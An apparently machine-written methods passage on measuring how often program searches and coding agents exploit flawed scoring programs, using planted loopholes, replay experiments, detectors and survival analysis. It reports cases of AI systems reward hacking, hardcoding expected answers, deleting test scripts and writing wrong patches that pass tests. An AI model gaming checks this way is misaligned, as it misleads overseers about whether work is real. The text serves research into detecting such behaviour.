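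The experiment uses repeated play rather than evolution, since it has no population and no selection between candidates. The exploit carries over to later games through the model's memory, whereas an evolutionary search copies the program that contains it. The experiment does record the first discovery in each run, which most of the program-search studies do not. The two models that never hacked still count in the denominator of the discovery rate.

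Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of three games while giving the model only one game per run. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with difficulty. The exploit rate can therefore rise without more attempts, and comparing short searches on easy tasks with long searches on hard ones could make an effect of difficulty look like an effect of budget.

They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, so a smaller budget within the game meant a harder task. If Wordle followed the general pattern of more hacking on harder tasks, a larger budget would have led to fewer hacks, perhaps because the model could win honestly. More search could similarly reduce exploits in evolving programs when exploits are attractive mainly because the honest solution is hard.

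### How the split between runs and iterations changes the results

The best search strategy can depend on how researchers divide the budget. On a task that plans data transfers between cloud data centres, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX had the worst average score with one run but the best score with forty, while OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. They also resampled their logged runs 2,000 times to see how often a smaller budget gave a different ranking from the full budget. On every task, the ranking became reliable only after a large part of the budget had been used.

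Exploits alone can determine which search strategy ranks first. On the transaction task, where two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with an exploit, AdaEvolve had the highest average score for a single run, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploits scored the reported maximum of 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would have placed it last. EvoX was the only strategy whose best program scheduled every transaction, and it ranked last with 40 runs.

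Oved and colleagues also report the best way to divide the budget for each strategy. For AdaEvolve on this task, they recommend 38 runs of 40 iterations, even though the budget allowed 40 runs of 200. A result this close to the maximum after 40 iterations suggests that both runs had found the exploit by then.

If so, the exploit rate was 5% after 40 iterations and still 5% after 200. This looks like a plateau, but it is based on only two discoveries. If an exploit were equally likely to appear at any iteration, both would occur in the first 40 about 4% of the time.

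The chance of finding an exploit with a fixed number of proposals would then depend heavily on the number of runs. If m of n logged runs found the exploit by a certain iteration, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two exploits in 40 runs, a budget of 800 proposals gives these results:

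| Runs | Iterations per run | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 19% |
| 10 | 80 | 44% |
| 20 | 40 | 76% |

A researcher trying to get the highest score from 800 proposals would choose many short runs, which is also the best way to find the exploit. Oved and colleagues recommend 19 runs of 40 iterations for a tenth of the full budget.

Their method recalculates results from logged runs, so researchers could use it to study exploits at different budgets without running new searches, if they check every candidate and not just the highest-scoring ones.

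The ranking of strategies by exploit rate is more stable than the ranking by score in that it doesn't change with the number of independent runs. A strategy with a higher exploit rate per run also has a higher chance of finding an exploit in any number of runs of the same length. The ranking can still change with the number of iterations per run, because one strategy might find exploits early and then level off while another finds them later.

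Results can also depend on whether researchers measure the budget in proposals or tokens. In Vesper's runs with gpt-5.2-codex, the share of proposed programs flagged as exploits was about 2.1 times as high when agents could search past attempts. Those runs also produced more programs from the same 40 million tokens, so the number of flagged programs per million tokens was about 3.5 times as high (2.3 compared with 0.65).

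## Designing an experiment that varies the budget

No study described so far varied population size and the number of generations separately while counting exploits in every run. A researcher could run such an experiment in about a day on one computer by choosing a task that is quick to score and planting loopholes in advance.

### A task with a computable true objective

A good task is to evolve a program that sorts eight numbers, because a computer can check such a program completely. Eight numbers have only 40,320 possible orders. Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, evolved sorting programs and gave them credit for partial progress. For each list, he added up how far the number in each position was from the number that belonged there, which gives a forward distance F. Doing the same against the list in reverse order gives a distance R. The score is

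(R − F) / (R + F)

A sorted list scores 1 and a reversed one scores −1. A program that returns 1, 3, 2 has F = 2 and R = 4, so it scores 1/3.

The proxy score is the average over 20 random orders, which are redrawn each generation. The true score is the average over all 40,320 orders, calculated by a separate program that the search can't influence. The two scores share a scale, and the true score has no sampling error. Calculating the true score takes about as long as 2,000 ordinary evaluations, so the researcher would do it only for the leading candidate at about ten checkpoints per run.

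### Planting the loopholes

Each candidate is a sequence of 20 statements from a set of 40. Most statements move numbers around, but some write to memory that the scoring program also uses, a flaw included on purpose. Certain consecutive writes change how the scoring works. For example, one pair sets the length of the list being sorted to zero, and the scoring program counts an empty list as sorted.

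A sequence that needs more statements is harder to hit by chance:

| Loophole | Statements needed in a row | Do partial sequences raise the score? | Random programs that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | No | 1 in 84 |
| Medium | 3 | No | 1 in 3,600 |
| Hard | 4 | No | 1 in 150,000 |
| Stepped | 4 | Yes | 1 in 150,000 |

A sequence of four statements can start at any of 17 positions in the program, and the chance that it appears at a given position is 1 in 40⁴. The hard and stepped loopholes use the same four statements, so any difference between them comes from rewarding the steps.

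A complete exploit scores 0.7 in a randomly chosen half of the runs and 1.2 in the other half. A correct sorting program scores 1, so honest programs can outscore the exploit only in the first group.

The scoring program contains a marker for each loophole. When a candidate first completes the loophole's sequence, the marker records the run, the generation and the evaluation number. The marker must not affect the search. Magma had to solve the same problem for its planted bugs.

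Each loophole gets its own scoring program. If all four shared one, the easy exploit could take over and keep the search from finding the others. A fifth scoring program with all four loopholes is useful for studying what happens after the first discovery.

### Adding flaws that nobody planted

Planting loopholes in a scoring program lets experimenters record exactly when a search finds each one and what fraction it finds. They can then measure how population size and the number of generations affect the discovery of a flaw of known difficulty, but not how many flaws an ordinary scoring program has or how hard those are to find.

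The natural arm uses scoring programs with accidental flaws, and the sorting task offers a simple example. Stimpson used new lists in every generation because, with fixed lists, one of his sets of statements sometimes failed to produce a working program. He doesn't give the reason, but programs may have adapted to the particular lists. Using the same three lists for a whole run would recreate this weakness, which would be detectable with the true score.

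A harder test would use a real evaluator, such as the one in the cache experiment by Poudel and colleagues, which did not count the entries a program kept. Since the flaw is known, a few lines of code could detect programs that exploit it. The grid would have to be smaller because a language model writes the programs. With population sizes and generation counts of 4, 12 and 36, running every combination once would take 2,704 proposals, or roughly 43 to 105 million tokens at the rates Oved and colleagues measured.

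The method the model uses to edit code must stay the same in every run. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, reports that exploits were significantly more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it was restricted to small edits. If only the larger searches used whole-file rewrites, their exploit rate would rise even if the budget had no effect.

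The experiment will leave some natural flaws undiscovered. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found flaws in scientific grading programs by altering correct answers in known ways, such as scaling them or shuffling their rows, and checking whether the graders still accepted them. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong answers, but language models that attacked the same tasks had exploited none of the five. So if the search finds no exploits in the natural arm, the scoring may be sound or the search may have missed a flaw.

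The exploit rate also depends on the strength of the search. Rajan asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 software tasks. With the same tests and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

### The factorial grid

A *factorial* experiment tries every combination of its settings. With population sizes (N) of 10, 100 and 1,000 and the same three values for generations (G), there are nine combinations, or *cells*. Each cell below gives the number of evaluations, followed by the chance that a purely random search of that size finds the hard loophole:

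| | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population 10** | 100 (0.07%) | 1,000 (0.7%) | 10,000 (6%) |
| **Population 100** | 1,000 (0.7%) | 10,000 (6%) | 100,000 (49%) |
| **Population 1,000** | 10,000 (6%) | 100,000 (49%) | 1,000,000 (99.9%) |

Running each cell of one arm once takes about 1.23 million evaluations. Eight arms with 100 runs per cell would take just under a billion, or 27 hours on a processor that scores 10,000 programs per second. Separate runs for each number of generations are worth the extra computation, because reading the results for 10 and 100 generations from the early part of the 1,000-generation runs would save only a tenth of the evaluations and leave some cells sharing runs.

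The number of evaluations can't be a third factor because population size and generations already determine it:

log evaluations = log N + log G

Suppose a researcher models the exploit rate, on some suitable scale, as

a + b log N + c log G + d log evaluations

If b = c = 0 and d = 1, only evaluations matter. If b = c = 1 and d = 0, population size and generations matter equally and evaluations have no additional effect. Both settings predict the same result in every cell, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

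The researcher can instead replace log N and log G with the total, log N + log G, and the shape, log N − log G, which are uncorrelated in a balanced grid. The total shows the effect of searching more, and the shape shows the effect of using the same number of evaluations for a larger population or for more generations.

Comparing cells with equal N × G shows how the shape of the search affects the exploit rate. Three cells use 10,000 evaluations. If their exploit rates are the same, only the number of evaluations seems to matter at that budget. If the rate is far higher with 10 candidates and 1,000 generations, repeated selection must be helping the search find the exploit. Two cells use 1,000 evaluations and two use 100,000, so the researcher can check whether the effect of shape changes with the budget.

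An experiment can include a third factor if it can vary separately from the other two. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024), which studies a method of choosing parents, counts each test case considered for a candidate as an evaluation, so the number of test cases is a third factor in its design. With a population of 50 and a budget of 1.5 billion evaluations, the search runs for 300,000 generations with 100 test cases, but only 60,000 with 500. The number of independent runs could be another factor.

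### Earlier experiments on population and generations

Researchers have often compared large populations with long runs at a fixed budget, but they measured performance, not exploits. The best split depends on the problem. *Optimising Optimisers with Push GP* (2019) evolves optimisation algorithms that are each allowed 1,000 evaluations. Running one candidate for 1,000 iterations worked best on one problem, while running five candidates for 200 iterations seemed best on another. *Optimizing LLVM Pass Sequences with Shackleton* (2022), which searches for faster compiled programs, recommends devoting more of the budget to population size.

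Stimpson's results show how large the difference between problems can be. He measured the median number of generations needed to evolve a working sorting program:

| Statements available | Population | Median generations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare-and-swap, loops | 20 | 771.5 | 15,430 |
| Compare-and-swap, loops | 160 | 25 | 4,000 |
| Simpler, lower-level set | 20 | 33,025 | 660,500 |
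| Simpler, lower-level set | 1,280 | 5,544 | 7,096,320 |

With compare-and-swap and loops, the larger population needed about a quarter of the evaluations. With the lower-level statements, it needed nearly 11 times as many. Stimpson increased the number of parents along with the population, so selection strength stayed roughly constant.

The experiment needs replicate runs as well as equal numbers of evaluations. *Increasing population size versus increasing generations*, which analyzes a test of how widely a search explores, compares two population sizes using 50 runs of each at the same number of evaluations. Runs with 500 candidates outscored runs with 1,000 in only about 9% of the 2,500 possible pairings, and in none of them on a measure of how many starting points the search had covered.

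Some published comparisons change population size and total search at the same time. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) increased the population from 6 to 20 but kept the number of rounds at eight. Performance improved up to a population of 10 and then flattened, while the number of tokens nearly doubled between 10 and 20. The improvement from 6 to 10 could have come from greater variety or just from more search.

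The grid can't represent a population that changes size during a run. *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE* (2026) tests constant populations from 100 to 100 million under a fixed computing budget, as well as populations that start large and then shrink. If the discovery of exploits depends strongly on shape, shrinking populations would be worth testing next.

### Controls

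The **random search** arm scores freshly generated random programs, with the same number of evaluations as each cell of the grid. It measures what can be found just by evaluating that many programs, without evolving them. A stricter version keeps mutation and crossover but picks parents at random, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of modifying existing programs.

Evolution does not always beat random search. Stimpson also measured how often random programs sort correctly, so it is possible to calculate how many a random search would need:

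| Statements available (2 variables) | Random programs that work | Median evaluations, random search | Median evaluations, evolution with population 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare-and-swap, loops | 1 in 760 | 530 | 4,840 |
| Lower-level, with compare-and-swap | 1 in 390,000 | 268,000 | 602,000 |
| Lower-level, with plain swap | 1 in 31 million | 21.5 million | 699,000 |

Evolution would be about nine times slower than random search on the easiest problem and 31 times faster on the hardest. The same pattern could hold for exploits. Without a random-search arm, a researcher might credit evolution with finding an easy exploit that random search would have found sooner.

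**A sound evaluator.** This arm closes the loopholes but leaves the markers on, so they still record forbidden sequences, which no longer earn anything. Any gap between the winner's proxy score and its true score then comes from selecting lucky programs. The arm also supplies the honest baseline for measuring severity.

If the sound and flawed arms use the same random seeds, their runs on the easy, medium and hard loopholes should be identical until a candidate first completes the sequence. These loopholes give no points before then, so both arms select the same parents. If two matched runs differ earlier, the software has a bug. On the stepped loophole, the runs should diverge as soon as a partial sequence earns points, and how much earlier the flawed arm discovers the exploit would measure how much the steps help.

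Data from the grid can be used to compare many short runs with one long run on the same total budget. Suppose 20% of runs with 100 candidates and 100 generations find an exploit. Ten such runs use 100,000 evaluations and find at least one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If one run with 100 candidates and 1,000 generations finds an exploit only 55% of the time, long runs are probably getting stuck. If it finds one 98% of the time, the later generations are benefiting from the earlier ones.

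### After the first exploit

The experimenter needs a fixed rule for what happens when a marker records an exploit. There are three useful options:

- **Stop.** The run ends. This is enough to measure the time to first discovery.
- **Patch.** The scoring program closes the loophole, rescores the population and continues. This measures how many different loopholes one run can find.
- **Let it spread.** The run continues with the flaw. This measures takeover, severity, and whether an honest program ever regains the lead.

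All three versions of a run are identical until the first exploit, where the stopped version ends. The software can therefore save the run's state at that point and continue it twice, once with the patch and once without.

Ishibashi and colleagues bar the exploiting candidate from having children. This is a weaker form of patching because it leaves the flaw in place, so the search can keep finding new versions of the same exploit.

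In the sorting task, the experimenter can close a planted loophole exactly, but patching natural flaws is riskier. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct solution. A patch like that could lower the exploit rate by rejecting correct solutions too. Before the run continues, each patch should therefore be checked to confirm that it accepts a known correct program and rejects the exploit.

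### Replaying from saved generations

If exploits become more common late in a run, the search may simply have had more chances to find them, or its current population may be closer to the exploit than the original one was. Replay experiments can distinguish these explanations by restarting the search from populations saved at different times.

The design is modeled on a biological experiment that Richard Lenski's laboratory began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The populations live on glucose, but the growth medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* can't normally use as food when oxygen is present. Each day, the laboratory moves 1% of each population to fresh medium, where the bacteria grow for about 6.6 generations. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations.

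Bacteria that could use citrate appeared in one of the 12 populations just before generation 31,500. The mutation might have been extremely rare, or it might have become possible only after earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, investigated this by replaying evolution from the frozen samples. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, his dissertation on the project, gives the results:

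| Starting point | Cells tested | Citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| Original ancestor | 8.4 trillion | None |
| 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations | 9 trillion | None |
| Later clones | Not given in the summary | Significantly more likely to appear |

If one in 2.8 trillion ancestral cells could use citrate, the test of the ancestor would have found at least one such cell about 95% of the time. Blount concludes that earlier mutations had raised the chance of the final one, though that chance was still very low. His genome analysis suggests that at least two earlier mutations were involved.

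Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that citrate use had still evolved in only one of the 12 populations after 30 years. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that this shows dependence on a particular history. A replay of a computer search should therefore use the same scoring and selection as the original run, since different conditions could make an exploit easier or harder to reach at every stage.

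In the sorting experiment, the researcher could save the whole population after 0, 10, 30, 100 and 300 generations, then start 20 new runs from each save with different random seeds and the same additional budget, such as 100 generations. If longer searches find the exploit more often only because they have more chances, the exploit rate in the new runs should be about the same from every save. If the population also gets closer to the exploit over time, the rate should be higher from later saves. The rate should rise in this way for the stepped loophole but not for the hard one, which might even become less likely to be found as useful statements fill the program.

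The researcher has to check that a saved population doesn't already contain the exploit. Lenski's laboratory had this problem in 2003, when the flask with the citrate users became unusually cloudy. The staff suspected contamination and restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. The restarted culture became cloudy within three weeks, but this was probably not an independent discovery, because the first citrate users had appeared before the sample was frozen. In the sorting experiment, the markers would identify populations that already contained the exploit.

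The choice of runs to replay can also create a false trend. Suppose half of the runs have a 10% chance of finding the exploit in each 100 generations and the other half have a 1% chance. The average chance is 5.5% at the start, but only 3.5% among runs that still lack the exploit after 1,000 generations, because most of those runs are from the second half. No individual run has become less likely to find it. The researcher should therefore compare different saves from the same run. The replays should also include runs that never found the exploit, because runs that found it may be unusual.

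*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) also counts experiments that run many initially identical populations in parallel as a kind of replay. Independent runs within each cell of the grid are replays in this sense.

Replay could also help explain the 1,500-iteration run by Poudel and colleagues, in which an exploit displaced a legitimate program. They say that one run isn't enough to tell whether a result is repeatable or came from a lucky lineage. Restarting the search from the archive as it stood at several earlier iterations would show how often each outcome recurs.

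### Detecting exploits without a marker

The natural arm needs another way to recognise exploits. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared several methods on 154 hard programming problems. Its setup let coding agents read and edit the test files but hid up to 30% of the test cases.

*Held-out tests* flag programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. Three agents wrote 14 such programs, of which seven were exploits, three were shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a case. Held-out tests can also miss exploits, since three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed both the visible and the hidden tests. On the clearly specified problems, Claude Code hardcoded the expected answers in three programs, and two of them failed even the visible tests. A search would probably discard such programs, but they would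 still count as discovered exploits.

File checks detect changes to the tests. In EvilGenie, Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed. A simple file check would wrongly count this as an exploit.

A *model judge* is a language model that reads a program and decides whether it is an exploit. As a judge, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 exploits (16.7%) and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other programs. With only 12 exploits, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The miss rate may also be underestimated because Gabor and colleagues used *human review* mainly for programs that an automatic method had flagged. They spot-checked some of the others, but an exploit that no method noticed would probably not be among the 12.

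Rajan's audit found much higher error rates for a different kind of judgement. A language model predicted whether a new test would block a particular exploit, and Rajan then ran the test. Even after he removed tests that failed on the correct solution, the model was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases he could check (38%). This is a good reason to run the code whenever that can settle the question, though the error rate for classifying programs may be different.

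Reviewers can also disagree about the same programs. In an audit of 873 patches that had passed their tests, two language models agreed that 6.4% were wrong fixes, while 10.5% were wrong according to at least one of them. Changing reviewers partway through an experiment could therefore substantially change the measured exploit rate even if the true rate stayed the same.

### How a detector can hide or create a trend

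A detector that misses subtle exploits distorts the trend if exploits become more or less subtle as the budget grows. Suppose it catches 95% of obvious exploits and 30% of subtle ones:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden trend:** runs with an exploit | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those exploits that are subtle | 10% | 80% |
| Runs in which the detector finds one | 18% | 17% |
| **False trend:** runs with an exploit | 20% | 20% |
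| Share of those exploits that are subtle | 80% | 10% |
| Runs in which the detector finds one | 9% | 18% |

In the first case, the exploit rate doubles but the measured rate stays flat. In the second, the exploit rate is constant but the measured rate doubles.

False alarms can make the measured exploit rate rise with the budget even if the search never finds an exploit. Suppose a judge with a 1% false alarm rate reads every candidate, and the researcher counts a run as exploited if the judge flags any of them. If the judge's errors are independent, about 10% of runs without exploits would have a false alarm with 10 candidates, 63% with 100, and almost all with 1,000. If the judge makes the same mistake about similar programs, fewer runs would have a false alarm, but the share would still grow with the budget.

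To avoid this, the judge could read the same number of candidates from every run, and the researcher could confirm each flag by running the program or having a person review it. Reviewers should not know which cell a program came from. They should also check a random sample of unflagged programs from every cell, since missed exploits would otherwise go unnoticed.

The researcher can test the judge on programs from the planted arm, where the markers identify every exploit, and measure its errors at each budget. If the judge misses 10% of exploits at 1,000 evaluations and 50% at 100,000, a flat exploit rate in the natural arm should not count as evidence of a plateau. The test works best if the planted exploits are about as hard to recognise as the natural ones.

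### What each account predicts

An exploit rate that rises, levels off or falls can have different causes, and the arms help to separate them:

| Arm or comparison | Only the number of draws matters | The search builds towards the exploit | Runs settle where they can't reach it | Honest programs catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with equal N × G | Same discovery rate | More discoveries with more generations | Fewer discoveries in small, long runs | Fewer exploits as outputs in longer runs |
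| Random search | Same discovery rate as evolution | Fewer discoveries than evolution | More discoveries than evolution at large budgets | No prediction |
| Loss against the sound evaluator | Grows until every run has the exploit | Grows sooner | Levels off | Shrinks towards zero |
| Several short runs or one long run | Same chance of discovery | Long run ahead | Short runs ahead | Long run returns an exploit less often |
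| Patching | As many distinct loopholes as random search | Stepped loophole found well before the hard one | Fewer distinct loopholes than separate runs find | No prediction |
| Replay from later generations | Same discovery rate | Rate rises | Rate falls | Exploit takes over less often |
| Natural flaws | Discovery follows random sampling | Discovery rises faster than random sampling | Discovery flattens below 100% | Exploits as outputs peak and then decline |

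Different accounts could be true of different loopholes in the same experiment. For example, the stepped loophole might fit the second column while the hard one fits the first. Honest programs can catch up with the exploit only in the runs where it scores 0.7, so the runs where it scores 1.2 show whether anything else could make exploits disappear.

### Are planted loopholes too artificial?

An experiment that plants a few neat flaws may not represent real scoring programs, which have an unknown number of messy ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this concern. Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated systems of rules, such as airline ticketing. In 32, they restored real loopholes by removing the amendments that had closed them, and in the other 40 they planted loopholes. Several search methods looked for profitable strategies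 with the same number of attempts. The share found levelled off much earlier for planted loopholes than for real ones. When Liu and colleagues extended five of the systems with real loopholes from 10 to 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and patched each loophole after its discovery, new ones kept appearing.

However, the total share found was similar. Their evolutionary method found 53% of the known real loopholes, and 52% and 59% of the two groups of planted ones. Nearly all the real ones it found came within its first ten strategies. Some of the new loopholes in the longer runs may be repeats, because some later strategies kept the same mechanism and adapted to the wording of the patch.

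How an experimenter constructs a flaw can also change the exploit rate greatly. Gabor and colleagues compared their EvilGenie results with those from ImpossibleBench, which alters tests so that no honest program can pass them. GPT-5 exploited about 0% of the altered ImpossibleBench problems, but 4 of the 9 EvilGenie problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. A 30% exploit rate on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence of the rate in someone else's project.

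The planted arm measures only how the discovery of a flaw of known difficulty changes with population size and generations. To test whether the result applies to natural flaws, the researcher can measure how often random programs use one and place it on the same scale. If random programs use it 1 time in 10,000, its discovery rate should fall between those of the medium and hard loopholes at every budget. A large departure from this prediction would be evidence for the objection.

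The share of random programs that use a flaw doesn't fully measure how hard the flaw is to find. When Stimpson made sorting harder by adding variables, with a score that rewarded partial progress, the number of generations grew roughly as one over the square root of the share of random programs that worked. For an all-or-nothing loophole under independent draws, the number of evaluations would grow as one over that share, so a flaw 100 times rarer would take 100 times as long to find instead of about 10. The experiment should therefore compare natural flaws with both the hard and the stepped loopholes.

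Experimenters can also plant copies of real flaws, which would make the loopholes more realistic while keeping exact markers. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the AlphaEvolve team had already gathered common exploit patterns into the prompt of the agent that checks new experiments, and some of these could be planted. Experimenters would still miss flaws that nobody has recognised, so even the natural arm can give only a lower limit on how many exploits a search finds.

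## Estimating exploit rates from finished runs

An experiment with markers and a fixed budget leaves a log that gives, for each run, the generation of the first exploit or the generation at which the run stopped without one. The following example uses invented data. A researcher runs the same search 60 times, with a population of 100 and one planted loophole. Twenty runs stop after 100 generations, twenty after 200 and twenty after 400:

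| Generation limit | Evaluations per run | Generation of the first exploit, in runs that found one | Runs without an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 12, 41, 77 | 17 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 9, 22, 38, 64, 93, 118, 142, 187 | 12 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 17, 30, 58, 85, 124, 171, 233, 288, 361 | 11 |

The exploit rates are 15%, 40% and 45%. With only 20 runs each, the true rates could plausibly range from 3% to 38%, 19% to 64% and 23% to 68%, respectively.

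### Why the average discovery time misleads

The runs that found the exploit took 43 generations on average with the shortest limit, 84 with the middle one and 152 with the longest. All 60 runs used the same search, so the higher averages don't mean that the longer runs searched more slowly. A run that stops at generation 100 can't record a discovery at generation 233, so a short limit leaves out later discoveries and lowers the average.

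Counting the unsuccessful runs as if they had found the exploit at their last generation doesn't solve the problem. The averages become 92, 154 and 288, which still depend mostly on the limit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) makes the same substitution in a study of reinforcement learning, where the event is the first training step at which at least half of a language model's sampled answers exploit the scoring. It mainly reports medians, which the substitution doesn't change as long as more than half of the runs reach the event. In the invented data, no group has that many successful runs, so each median would equal the limit.

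Even a valid median can be noisy. Deng and colleagues trained a model ten times with each of eight recipes and repeatedly split the ten runs into two halves. The median of five runs differed from the median of the other five by about 24% on average.

Stimpson avoided the problem by letting every search continue until it succeeded. He still used medians, because the discovery times had a long tail and one unusual run could shift the mean considerably. Few researchers can run searches this way, because an exploit may never appear.

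### Building a Kaplan–Meier curve

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Hazimeh and colleagues applied to fuzzing, multiplies together the shares of runs that got through each period without an exploit, counting only the runs that were still going:

| Generations | Runs still searching at the start | Runs that find the exploit | Share that do not | Estimated share still without an exploit at the end |
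|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 60 | 12 | 48/60 | 80% |
| 101–200 | 31 | 5 | 26/31 | 80% × 26/31 = 67% |
| 201–400 | 14 | 3 | 11/14 | 67% × 11/14 = 53% |

Of the 48 runs with no exploit at generation 100, 17 stop there, which leaves 31 for the next row. The 17 runs count only in the first row. The full method updates the estimate at every discovery, but it gives the same values at generations 100, 200 and 400 because runs stop only at those generations.

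The estimated exploit rates are 20%, 33% and 47%, compared with the original 15%, 40% and 45%. The estimate for 100 generations is better because it uses all 60 runs instead of 20. *Too much information* (2022), which applies the method to logic-solving programs stopped at a time limit, notes that if no run were censored, the curve would show the share of runs without a discovery so far.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that a run's stopping time is unrelated to how close the run was to an exploit. A fixed generation limit satisfies this assumption. The assumption fails if a researcher stops a run because its scores look suspicious, or if an exploit crashes the run before the marker records it. Searches that stop when they find an honest solution need separate treatment, because Kaplan–Meier would estimate how often exploits would appear if those runs had continued, rather than how often they appear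 in practice.

Fewer than half of the runs found the exploit by generation 400, so the median discovery time is unknown, though it is probably longer than 400 generations. We can instead use the *restricted mean survival time*, which is the average number of generations without an exploit up to a fixed cutoff and equals the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to that point. With a cutoff at generation 400, it is 281 generations. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same measure, over at most 20 steps, for how long language-model agents go without taking an action that ends the episode.

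### Reading the hazard

The *hazard* is the chance that a run finds its first exploit in the next generation, given that it has found none so far. To estimate it, divide the number of discoveries in a period by the total number of generations that runs spent searching without an exploit:

| Generations | Discoveries | Generations searched without an exploit, all runs | Hazard per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
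| 1–100 | 12 | 5,346 | 0.22% |
| 101–200 | 5 | 2,842 | 0.18% |
| 201–400 | 3 | 2,482 | 0.12% |

Independent draws would produce a flat hazard. A rising hazard suggests that the search is building towards the exploit, while a falling hazard suggests that runs are getting stuck or that some were never likely to find it.

The hazard in the invented data seems to fall by almost half, but a difference this small could easily arise by chance. A flat hazard of 0.19%, the average over all generations, would give about 10, 5.3 and 4.7 expected discoveries in the three periods, compared with the 12, 5 and 3 in the data.

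Researchers can also estimate how the hazard depends on the search's settings. Each run contributes one row of data per generation until it finds an exploit or stops, and a logistic regression predicts which rows contain a discovery. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses this method with a separate term for each step. In the factorial grid, the regression could include population size, which would allow a larger population to raise the hazard without changing its shape.

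Pooling tasks of different difficulty can also produce a falling hazard, because the runs still searching late on are mostly on the hard tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) analyses this problem for curves showing how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths. Zhao shows that many of these curves could equally come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, although several analysts had concluded from such curves that an agent's risk of failing declines as a task goes on. Zhao also shows that repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish the two explanations.

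The same test works for exploits. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of the same task both lack an exploit at generation 100 equals the chance that one run lacks an exploit at generation 200. For example, if half of the tasks had a hazard of 1% per generation and the other half 0.1%, both chances would be 48%. If the share of pairs in which both runs lack an exploit at generation 100 is higher than the share of single runs that lack one at generation 200, the hazard is rising within tasks. If it is lower, the hazard is falling.

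The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together may share infrastructure or produce nearly identical results, so they agree more often and can make a flat hazard look as if it rises. Zhao addresses this by comparing only runs from different batches.

### Koza's computational effort

John Koza, who developed genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs), faced the same problem with censored runs. As *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2007) quotes him, when a run fails within its generation limit, nobody can know if or when it would have succeeded. He therefore measured how many evaluations a researcher would need to have a 99% chance of success, allowing for several independent runs. Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, set out the calculation:

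1. Run the search many times with population size N, and find P(i), the share of runs that have succeeded by generation i.
2. Calculate how many runs of i generations give at least one success with probability z: R = ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − P(i)), rounded up.
3. Multiply to get the number of evaluations, N × i × R.
4. Repeat for every i. The lowest result is the *computational effort*, E.

To adapt this to exploits, count a run as successful when it discovers one. E is then the amount of search that would almost certainly expose the loophole, so a larger E means a loophole that is harder to find. With z = 99%, the invented data give:

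| Generation at which each run stops | Runs with an exploit by then | Runs needed | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.7% | 67 | 147,400 |
| 100 | 20% | 21 | 210,000 |
| 200 | 33% | 12 | 240,000 |
| 400 | 47% | 8 | 320,000 |

The value is lowest at generation 22, so E is 147,400. A 99% target suits someone looking for loopholes, but someone trying to avoid them would care more about when the risk reaches 5%, which happens at generation 17, after only 1,700 evaluations in a single run.

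The value of E in this example is probably too low. If the hazard were flat at 0.19%, finding the exploit would take about 246,000 evaluations whichever generation the runs stopped at. The minimum falls at generation 22 because four runs happened to have found the exploit by then. The minimum of many noisy estimates tends to be one that is low by chance, as in the optimizer's curse.

Christensen and Oppacher (2002), in *An Analysis of Koza's Computational Effort Statistic for Genetic Programming*, found that the statistic tends to underestimate the true effort, by 25% or more at commonly used settings. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows, so a published result from a few runs may be impossible to match in a larger replication. The statistic also tends to put the best stopping point too early.

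Rounding up the number of runs adds a smaller error in the opposite direction. Barrero, R-Moreno and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Study on the Accuracy of Computational Effort in Genetic Programming*, found that rounding up raised E by about 5% on a problem that nearly every run solved and by about 1% or less on three harder ones. They recommend not rounding.

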